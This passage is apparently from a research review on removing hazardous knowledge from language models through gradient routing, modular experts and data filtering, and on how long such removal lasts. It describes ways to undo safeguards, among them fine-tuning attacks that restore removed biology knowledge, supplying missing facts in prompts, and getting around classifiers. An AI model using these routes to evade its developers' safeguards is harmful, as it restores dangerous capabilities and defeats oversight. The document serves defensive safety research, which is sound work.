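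| Training text | Reserved parameters while predicting | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget text | On | Reserved ones only |
| Labelled retain text | Set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled text | On | All |

One test of SGTM removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved for biology. A random tenth of the other articles served as labelled retain text, and the rest as unlabelled text.

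Two filtered models served as comparisons. The weak filter removed the biology articles from the training data, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The next table lists the compute penalty for each kind of text. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 5% less compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
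|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained with the same compute on fewer subjects. SGTM did slightly worse than an ordinary model. Shilov and colleagues report this gap as 5% in some places and 6% in others.

SGTM removed the most biology, but its penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter. A developer who wants a model that can still help with vaccine research would probably care more about the 38% than about the 5%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter made the model worse at these subjects by leaving out biology.

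The reserved parameters also learned biology badly. Even before deletion, the complete model had an 85% penalty on biology. This is a problem only for a developer who also wants a full model for approved laboratories. A variant with more reserved neurons and looser masking reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to produce both versions from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small MLPs to each layer beside the usual large one. The large MLP, called the core, is always on. Each small one is an auxiliary module for one subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

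*h*_out = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*_in)

Here *E*₁ is the core and *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on are the modules. The switch *m*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. The developer sets the switches in GRAM, whereas a mixture-of-experts model uses a router to choose its experts. A vaccine laboratory could therefore use the model with its virology module on while the public uses it with the module off.

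Two settings control what each part learns:

- When the model trains on a labelled subject, the core and that subject's module are both on. The module always learns. The core, along with the attention layers and everything else outside the modules, learns with probability *p*_as, which the researchers call auxiliary spread.
- When the model trains on general text, the core always learns. With probability *p*_cr, called core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also on and learns too.

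A higher *p*_as makes the model better at the subject but leaves more knowledge of the subject outside the module. NULLs, by comparison, let every text train the shared neurons.

Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects, because the same fall in loss can take much more training in one than in another. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into an amount of training. They train an ordinary model on all the text and fit a curve to its loss on each subject after *s* steps:

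*L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

Turning this around gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular loss, ℓ:

*L*⁻¹(ℓ) = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀

The compute ratio of another model is then

compute ratio = *L*⁻¹(its loss) / *L*⁻¹(the ordinary model's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good at the subject as the ordinary one. In an invented example, *A* is 10, *s*₀ is 0, α is 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, reaching a final loss of 3.98. A model without its virology module has a loss of 4.20 on virology, which the ordinary model reached after about 5,850 steps. The compute ratio is therefore 0.59, although the loss is only about 5% higher. Small differences in loss can produce large differences in the ratio, and a ratio of 0.59 doesn't mean the model can answer 59% of the questions.

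### Stories, virology and scale

The smallest experiment used children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. They compared GRAM with several alternatives:

- Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of topics.
- LoRA, a common kind of adapter, trains a core model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights for each topic.
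- MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens when it reads forget text.

The table gives the average compute ratios. For the last column, the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on 128 short samples from each removed topic.

| Method | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
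| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were within about 0.02 of filtering's in every column. Fine-tuning restored nearly everything MaxEnt had suppressed. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but its lower core score suggests that this is partly because the model was weaker overall.

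The next experiment used real subjects and a model with 800 million parameters, with a core text of 16 billion tokens from web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp (an uncommon programming language), with about 40 million tokens for each. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on core text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it needed one training run instead of five. Fine-tuning again undid most of MaxEnt's removal.

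LoRA did about as well as GRAM here, which weakens the case for gradient routing. If a developer has complete labels, it may be simpler to train on filtered text and add an adapter for each subject. Roland and colleagues also swapped the two designs, using adapters as GRAM modules and small MLPs as LoRA-style additions. The results depended on how they trained the modules and hardly at all on the design. They point out that adapters suit a small amount of text per subject but may lack the capacity for more.

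The two methods differed more when several modules were on at once. GRAM kept its virology score when the other three modules were also on, while LoRA's scores fell on every subject. GRAM's modules therefore seem to interfere very little with one another, even though GRAM never trained with all of them on. Simon would expect such weak interference between the parts of a nearly decomposable system. The researchers do not yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

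They then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, scores on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. They suggest this is because a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a large model gains more from facts specific to the subject and so loses more when it can't learn them.

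The results for the largest models are less certain. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. GRAM's score on virology with the module on was also unexpectedly high at 5 billion. They trace this to a change in the training procedure. In the smaller GRAM runs, each step used only one kind of text, which hindered the modules' training, so the researchers trained them on their subjects three or four times as often to compensate. At 5 billion, each step mixed several kinds of text, but the researchers kept the extra repetition. In a test at 200 million parameters without that repetition, mixing alone raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11.

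Nobody has shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Missing labels and absorption

Gradient routing has a clear advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as core text, so the core learned virology from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM instead trained on the unlabelled text with the core and every module switched on.

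| Method | Core text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | about 0.99 | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

To get this result, the researchers had to change GRAM's design, cutting the core MLP to 95% of its usual width and each module from 10% to 1.25% of the usual MLP's width. Small modules may therefore be better when labels are scarce, and a developer would have to know this before starting an expensive run. Still, the difference between 0.60 and 0.85 is much larger than the variation between their three runs.

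SGTM gave a similar result on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled forget text that in effect taught the rest of the model:

leakage = forget tokens an ordinary model would need for the same loss / unlabelled forget tokens

In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the module was deleted, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text that the filter misses.

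Leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging, especially because the number of reserved neurons stayed the same while the rest of the network grew. But these models are all tiny, and Spanish is easier to tell apart from English than virology is from immunology.

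Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind these results absorption. They suggest that labelled text builds useful features in the module, which then helps to predict related text that has no label. Because these predictions would already be good, little error would remain to train the same features into the rest of the network.

A toy model illustrates the last step. The core and a module contribute *c* and *m* to an answer that should total 1, and the loss is ½(*c* + *m* − 1)². Labelled text has already raised *m* to 0.8, while *c* is 0, so an error of 0.2 remains when unlabelled text arrives. If both parts learn at the same rate, *c* ends at 0.1 and *m* at 0.9, so deleting the module removes 90% of the answer. If the module is off during training on the unlabelled text, the core has to learn the whole answer and *c* ends at 1.

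Some direct evidence supports this account. Cloud and colleagues trained a model while steering only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. That dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Shilov and colleagues trained an SGTM model and then measured how Spanish and English text would change it with the masks off. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish text would change the reserved parameters much more than the others.

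However, both languages changed the other parameters by roughly similar amounts, English slightly more, which is hard to reconcile with leakage of about 1%. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they did not measure it. Roland and colleagues also say that nobody has confirmed that absorption explains GRAM's results. Absorption is a plausible mechanism with some support, but we can't yet predict how many labels a new subject would need.

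Absorption also conflicts with one of SGTM's improvements, because it happens only when the module is on, while the core learns to work alone only when the module is off. If the model reads an unlabelled virology paper with the module off, the core learns from it directly. *Selective modularity* warns about this risk. SGTM limits it by switching the reserved parameters off only for text confidently identified as harmless, which is why it left 90% of the non-biology articles unlabelled.

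### Experts trained separately

Some earlier, simpler designs keep subjects apart by giving each its own expert. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced every MLP in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions or Reddit comments. During training, each document passed through only the expert for its source. The experts shared the attention layers and the representations of the input words.

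Gururangan and colleagues also trained models without any data from the source in question, to find out how much removing an expert achieves. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so higher values mean worse predictions.

| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
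| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |

Removing the expert raised the loss on medical papers by 0.41, compared with 0.57 for a model never trained on any of them, so removal undid about 71% of the benefit of medical training. The rest of the benefit may have come through the shared layers, and Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert is not guaranteed to remove everything the model learned from the data that expert was trained on.

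DEMix works badly when one subject has much less text than the rest, because each expert has to learn everything, including grammar, from its own text. In the story experiment by Roland and colleagues, it scored only 0.25 on core topics and 0.18 on the topics it was supposed to keep. It also fails when labels are missing. Only one expert is on at a time, so unlabelled forest stories train the general expert instead of the forest expert. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the forest expert in such models, the loss on forest stories went down, because the general expert had been trained on far more text and was better at predicting them.

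*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shared layers' problem by freezing those layers. It starts with a model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public text. To add a dataset, its owner copies the public model's MLPs and trains only the copy and the numbers the router uses to select it. The public MLPs stay active during this training, so the new expert learns to work with them. The owners don't need to share their data or train together. The full model had eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters.

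If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes that expert, and no parameter trained on the owner's data remains. This is a stronger guarantee than GRAM, SGTM or DEMix can give, but it comes with some loss in performance. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for a model whose experts were all trained together on the same text with twice the compute. With equal compute, and therefore half the text, joint training averaged 46.3.

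The guarantee covers a dataset rather than a capability. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. But the public model, which has none of the seven added experts, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Deleting experts can therefore remove most of the full model's mathematical ability but only a little of its ability to write news. Virology could be closer to either case, depending on how much of it the public text contains.

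Like filtering and LoRA, FlexOlmo needs nearly complete labels. The public model learns from any virology papers left in the public text, and because the model is then frozen, that knowledge can't move to an expert later. A developer therefore has to choose between a firm guarantee about labelled text and better protection against missing labels.

### Training the core to work alone

All the successful methods have a core that works by itself. LoRA and FlexOlmo ensure this automatically, because the core is finished before any module is added. GRAM and SGTM train the core and module together, so the core also has to be trained without the module. The effect of this is clearest in GRAM's story experiments, where Roland and colleagues varied *p*_cr, the probability that a module is on while the model processes core text.

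| *p*_cr | Core topics, all modules removed | Core topics, one module on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | about 0.93 | about 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.79 | – |

The same kind of network can thus be easy or hard to separate into parts, depending on how it was trained. When a module was always on, the core came to rely on it, and removing all the modules lowered the score to 0.79. Removal was harmless when the modules were always off for core text, but switching one on disturbed the core because the module had never been trained not to interfere.

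A short calculation gives the same pattern. Let the core and a module contribute *c* and *m* to an answer on ordinary text that should total 1. If the module is on for a fraction *p* of the time, training minimises

½*p*(*c* + *m* − 1)² + ½(1 − *p*)(*c* − 1)²

For any *p* between 0 and 1, the minimum is at *c* = 1 and *m* = 0, so the core produces the whole answer and the module contributes nothing. If *p* is 1, any pair that adds up to 1 is equally good. Gradient descent starting from zero then brings each to 0.5, so deleting the module removes half the answer. If *p* is 0, the core still learns to output 1, but nothing keeps *m* at zero.

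Weak coupling alone doesn't ensure that a module can be removed without harming the rest of the network, because limiting the strength of each link doesn't limit the total damage. When the network is trained with the module switched off, the loss reflects that total damage. If the rest of the network depends on the module, whether through one strong link or 10,000 weak ones, the loss rises and gradient descent reduces the dependence. The links can still be strong when the model processes text about virology.

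On ordinary text, a GRAM module can meet the first two removability conditions. The core barely depends on the module, so the coupling that matters is weak, and a constant zero, the simplest possible interface, is a good enough replacement. The 0.7-billion-parameter model that Cloud and colleagues tested was not trained to work without its virology neurons, and deleting them raised the loss on web text by 1.94.

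The practice reduced performance on kept topics. The score fell from 1.05 to 0.92 as *p*_cr rose from 0 to 1, perhaps because the modules used more of their capacity for general text. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.2 and 0.5.

### What remains in the core

After removal, GRAM still scored 0.77 on the removed story topics, far above the ideal of 0. Filtering scored 0.78, so most of GRAM's remaining score can't be due to knowledge that leaked from the modules. It comes from other stories, from which the model learns how sentences work, what characters tend to do and how stories end.

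Varying *p*_as helps to separate what the core learned from labelled text from what it learned elsewhere.

| *p*_as | Core topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At 0, labelled stories on the four topics never changed the core, yet it scored 0.69 on them. At 1, every such story changed it, and the score rose to 0.89. The difference of 0.20 is roughly what the core learned from the labelled stories, though the core was also slightly better overall at 1. A developer can reduce that part by masking more strictly, but masking the labelled text won't remove the 0.69, which comes from material that the topics share with the other 44.

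Removing a module can remove its topic while keeping harmless skills that other topics also need, such as writing English. Given the start of a story about a strange whirring sound outside a boy's house, the model with its alien module on wrote about a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. Roland and colleagues also examined a few sentences token by token in the 800-million-parameter model. Removing the virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly affected ordinary words.

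For dangerous capabilities, though, the shared part may include more than grammar. A model can learn from chemistry and medicine how to design an experiment or interpret a failed one, and that skill would stay in the core. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, which is a poor way to detect the skill because most words in a virology paper don't depend on it. Their result for vocabulary is consistent with the Command A+ experiments, where features of the text separated more easily than reasoning did.

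This makes it hard to fully meet the condition that no copy exists elsewhere. The module can hold nearly everything that can be learned only from the labelled text, but the core keeps its own version of anything that can also be learned from other text. Roland and colleagues accept that when two capabilities overlap substantially, there may be no way to separate them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues are a little more hopeful, arguing that routing could isolate a narrower part of a shared capability than filtering can, because filtering has to discard whole documents.

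Selectivity is difficult to judge from these experiments for a similar reason. GRAM's score on core text barely changed when the researchers removed modules, but that score is an average over web pages, code and papers, so a loss in immunology would hardly affect it. SGTM's test did measure neighbouring subjects separately, and the penalty on them was 38%.

### How long removal lasts

Shilov and colleagues tested whether the removal lasted by training their models on equal amounts of biology and other text until the models were as good at biology as an ordinary model.

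| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. After SGTM, the model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, so it was relearning the subject almost from the beginning. After RMU, which scrambles a finished model's activations on the text it is meant to forget, the model needed less than a tenth.

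The SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models, which could by itself have slowed relearning. To check, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. Its biology knowledge came back faster at first, so some of it was probably easy to recover, but the rest came back slowly.

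GRAM's fine-tuning test was much easier to pass than the Wikipedia test. For each removed subject, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 samples of 1,024 tokens, about 0.5 million in total, for up to 200 passes. This was a twenty-fifth of the data needed to undo RMU's removal in the Wikipedia test, but it still undid most of MaxEnt's. The test can therefore expose weak methods, but it can't show how GRAM would withstand a determined attacker. Roland and colleagues expect that with much more data or compute, even filtered models would recover part of what they lack.

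The fixed budget also makes the results for larger models harder to interpret. The 0.5 million tokens equal about 22% of the 50-million-parameter model's training text on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the 5-billion-parameter model's. The larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the relatively smaller attack.

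GRAM and SGTM aim to match a model that never saw the dangerous text, but such a model can still learn the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this later learning harder. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on filtered text and repeatedly interrupted the training with steps that raised its loss on medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, it then needed over 20 times as many tokens of those papers as a model trained on filtered text without these steps.

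## If the module is removed, is the danger gone?

Removing a module can take away most of what a model knows about a narrow subject, but it probably leaves behind any dangerous skill that the model builds from general abilities. A user can also restore the lost knowledge by putting it in the prompt or letting the model search for it.

### Knowledge and skill

Specialised knowledge consists of particular facts, such as which laboratory method works for a certain virus. A model learns such a fact mainly from the few documents that contain it. A skill can draw on practice from many unrelated texts. To find a flaw in a program, for example, a model has to follow the code and work out how it handles input the programmer did not expect. It practises this whenever it trains on ordinary code and bug reports.

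A developer can route every paper on hacking into a module, but the rest of the network still learns to read code from the other training data.

The cybersecurity module in GRAM is an example. Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and measured the model's loss on similar papers. They trained the core on a large collection of computer code with only Lisp removed. With the module off, the model was worse at predicting security papers, but we can't tell from this whether it was worse at finding security flaws.

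In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. They suggest that leaving documents out of training works for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small part of the data. A tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Finding software flaws fits neither category well because it takes precision, but the relevant practice is spread across the training data.

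Models can also pick up knowledge from unexpected sources. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase (Rathi and Radford, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passes a filter.

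### Skills that depend on other skills

An experiment with toy tasks shows how much a complex skill can depend on simpler ones. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave small networks strings of 64 random bits, along with a signal indicating which bits to use. The network had to output whether the number of ones among those bits was odd or even. Four simple tasks each used a different group of four bits. A fifth task combined all four groups, so the answer depended on 16 bits.

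Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of them within about 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the combined task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because knowing 15 of the 16 bits gives no hint of the answer. A network that can already solve the simple tasks only has to combine four results. The simple tasks therefore work like the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, which let the burglar set one dial at a time.

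If a dangerous skill is a combination of harmless ones, removing the combination leaves in place the harmless skills that made it learnable. Someone who retrains the model would start from a much better position than the 40 networks that saw only the combined task. Removing the simple skills as well would make relearning harder, but it would also damage the harmless tasks that use them. This is an inference from the toy task, since Michaud and colleagues did not remove the combined skill and try to restore it. They describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that some narrow skills need no broad training. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't have to learn from a large body of text.

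They also tested whether skills have separate locations in a network. They trained networks on two families of tasks, then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first family's combined task. They deleted as many as they could without permanently losing that task, but a little further training often restored some of the second family's combined task as well. The result varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks further training restored the first task but not the second.

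They could separate the tasks better by first training the network on the task they wanted to keep, with this penalty added to the loss:

penalty = λ × Σ over neurons √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, its term in the sum is √2, or about 1.41. If two neurons share the same job equally, each needs weights of about 0.71, and their terms add up to 2. The penalty therefore favours putting a job in one neuron, whereas the usual penalty on squared weights is 2 in both cases. After this training, the unwanted task did not come back no matter how many neurons were deleted.

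That is encouraging for anyone who wants a small model with a single skill. But a developer who wants to remove only one capability needs to keep the rest, and the penalty tends to erase everything that the retained task doesn't use. To protect the model's other abilities while using this penalty, the developer would have to include all of them in the training.

The researchers then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in Python code. After some further training, models with components deleted at random did about as well as models that had lost the components that seemed least important for Python. This suggests the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least that their scoring method doesn't find one. The researchers did not test what the pruned models could still do outside Python.

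Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a model's breadth comes from many separate mechanisms, each for its own task, or from one general algorithm. Developers should be able to keep some separate mechanisms and discard others, but if there is one general algorithm, a dangerous skill may be just that algorithm applied to a dangerous problem, with no separate part to remove. Mathematics was difficult to separate from general reasoning in Command A+, which suggests that some abilities are closer to the single algorithm.

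### Measuring dual-use entanglement

Dual-use knowledge serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, calls the entanglement of the two uses "an intrinsic geometric property of transformer representations" and gives three causes: harmful and harmless work share a vocabulary, the early and middle layers represent them similarly, and networks store more features than they have dimensions. The paper cites earlier research for these causes but doesn't test them, and the third is disputed, at least for the neurons of current language models. Ronchetti also places harmful and legitimate questions on either side of a boundary, but explains that the boundary describes their content and is not a measured distance.

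What Ronchetti does measure is how much room harmless questions take up. The method records a model's activations on harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one on a similar subject. It then finds the directions that contain 95% of the activations' total squared length. If the columns of *V* are these directions, every change Δ*W* to a weight matrix becomes

Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

This has no effect on any activation within the protected directions. The protected directions took up an average of only 8% of the dimensions in the attention outputs of the last quarter of the layers, across four models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

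A developer can edit in the other 92%, but the hazardous knowledge may not be there. Ronchetti didn't measure how much the hazardous activations overlap with the protected directions, which is needed to find out. The protected space also grew with the number of questions. In the residual stream, it took up 4% of the dimensions with 10 questions, 16% with 100 and 27% with 500. It was still growing at that point, so covering all harmless security work would probably take up more of the dimensions.

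The accuracy results are more informative. Ronchetti tested the edited models on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One version of the method trains the model to do badly on hazardous text, and the other edits the weights in a single step. The table shows how much of its advantage over guessing each model lost.

| Model | Method | Lost on hazardous questions | Lost on MMLU |
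|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-3B | Training | 77% | 73% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Single edit | 52% | 41% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Single edit, protecting 90% | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Training | 5% | 2% |

Whenever a model lost much of its hazardous knowledge, it also lost a good deal of its general knowledge. Entanglement between the two could explain this, but so could a blunt removal method. MMLU covers law, history and other subjects that have little to do with hacking, so the largest losses look more like general damage. We would learn more about dual use from a test of defensive security knowledge.

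After the training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, but its accuracy on the hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before or after the training. The models still answered nearly all the harmless questions, but that test counted any answer as a success, even a wrong one.

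### A model that never saw the material

Data filtering is the best case for removal, because a model's parameters can't hold a fact it never had a chance to learn. GRAM did not clearly outperform filtering when the labels were complete, so a model with a deleted module can probably still do whatever a filtered model can.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, leaving out text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that contained such terms. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

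The researchers measured the result with WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on them. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that did not show the options. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no clear loss of ability outside biology. Because of this shortcut, a model in another unlearning study that still scores 40% on the original questions may know less than its score suggests.

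The filtered models also substantially resisted retraining on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after training could withstand. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, but getting good data may be a greater one. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

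Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Its performance in chemistry, biology, general knowledge and code did not fall significantly. The two studies' results probably differ partly because Chen and colleagues chose a filtering threshold that spared harmless abilities, whereas O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more text than necessary.

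Chen and colleagues also found that good labels are hard to get. Their most accurate classifier, as measured on documents a language model had written for the test, needed too much compute to run on all the training text. When they used it to double-check what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who routes text into a module also needs labels and could be misled in the same way.

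Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole training documents with discarding individual tokens, which also removes medical phrases from documents on other subjects. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. After token filtering, it did only as well as one trained with less than 1/7,000. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and its biology score fell slightly.

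The gap between 1/30 and 1/7,000 suggests that a model learns a lot of medicine from passing mentions. Routing whole documents into a module would leave those mentions in the core. A developer could route single words or phrases instead, as Cloud and colleagues did with "virus" and "vaccine".

Rathi and Radford say that even their token filter targets knowledge. It finds text about medicine, but some text may improve a capability without mentioning the subject. These three studies measured facts, short answers and the prediction of text. None tested whether a filtered model could find a flaw in a program or work out why an experiment had failed, so the evidence that filtering removes skills is much weaker than the evidence that it removes knowledge.

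### Information from outside the model

Users give a deployed model documents, and many models can search the web or run programs. A deployed model is therefore far from isolated from its environment, unlike Simon's building, which has perfectly insulated outside walls.

In the earlier formula for a steady state, part 1 depends only on the sum of its input from part 2, *W*₁₂*x*₂, and its outside input, *b*₁. If someone deletes part 2 and then adds the missing amount to *b*₁, part 1 returns to exactly its old value. Deleting part 2 more cleanly wouldn't prevent this. A prompt can't control a network's internal inputs this precisely, but it can often supply a missing fact.

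O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still understand facts they hadn't learned in training. A developer wants selective removal to preserve that ability, but it also lets a user supply the missing knowledge. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that online retrieval can restore a capability that a developer kept out of training.

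A method called circuit-breaking retrains a finished model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The model then fails questions even when the prompt contains the answers. However, when O'Brien and colleagues used circuit-breaking without filtering, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it. None of their defences, including filtering and circuit-breaking together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning on biological text with abstracts in the prompt.

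One objection is that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, people can find it themselves, so the model adds little. O'Brien and colleagues accept this. It is convincing for a single fact, but less so when a model reads dozens of papers and works out how they apply to a particular experiment, because then the help comes from the model's skill at reading and reasoning. Their test does not cover that case, since the abstract made every answer trivial. To test it, someone would have to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the relevant papers and a hard laboratory problem, and compare how they do.

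The facts a module can hold are therefore the easiest thing for a user to supply in a prompt. A prompt is less likely to supply a complex skill, but the core may already have it. Rathi and Radford add that larger models might learn a dangerous capability from a few examples in the prompt. They think filtering would still help because the model would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives monitoring systems more to detect.

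### Present safeguards and what modules would add

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check the conversations, restrict the model to approved customers, or send risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic uses a classifier to flag dangerous questions about nuclear technology. It caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless discussions of current events, but a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together classified them as harmless. Rathi and Radford point out that attackers still find ways around classifiers that take little effort.

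A removable module would limit what an attacker gains by getting past the classifier. The switch for a virology module would be on the company's server, so no prompt could turn the module on, and the attacker would reach a model without most of that knowledge. The company could also give each customer only the subjects they need. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 in their experiment with children's stories, the model stayed close to an ordinary one on the topics it kept, although its scores on removed topics rose a little.

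GRAM is still a research method that Anthropic has not used in its production models, and there are simpler ways to offer different levels of access. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a full one for trusted users. They found that a developer could add the missing subject back with fairly little compute, without training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with a database of dual-use knowledge. The database is easy to disconnect and exchanges only text with the model, so it meets the first two removability conditions better than most parts of a network do, but it can hold only what someone has written down.

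Classifiers and access rules don't protect a published model, because whoever downloads it can switch them off. The research group EleutherAI says in a blog post on its *Deep Ignorance* research that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only where the developer monitors how people use the model.

Developers of open models still rely heavily on such suppression. In November 2026 the company Reflection published Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model for coding and reasoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection filtered personal data and sexual content out of the training text, and plans to detect material related to specific harms in future. It trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, and in its tests the model refused or redirected 88.9% of them and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection rates the risks from biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and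 loss of control as limited, by which it means that Beam adds little to the danger from comparable open models.

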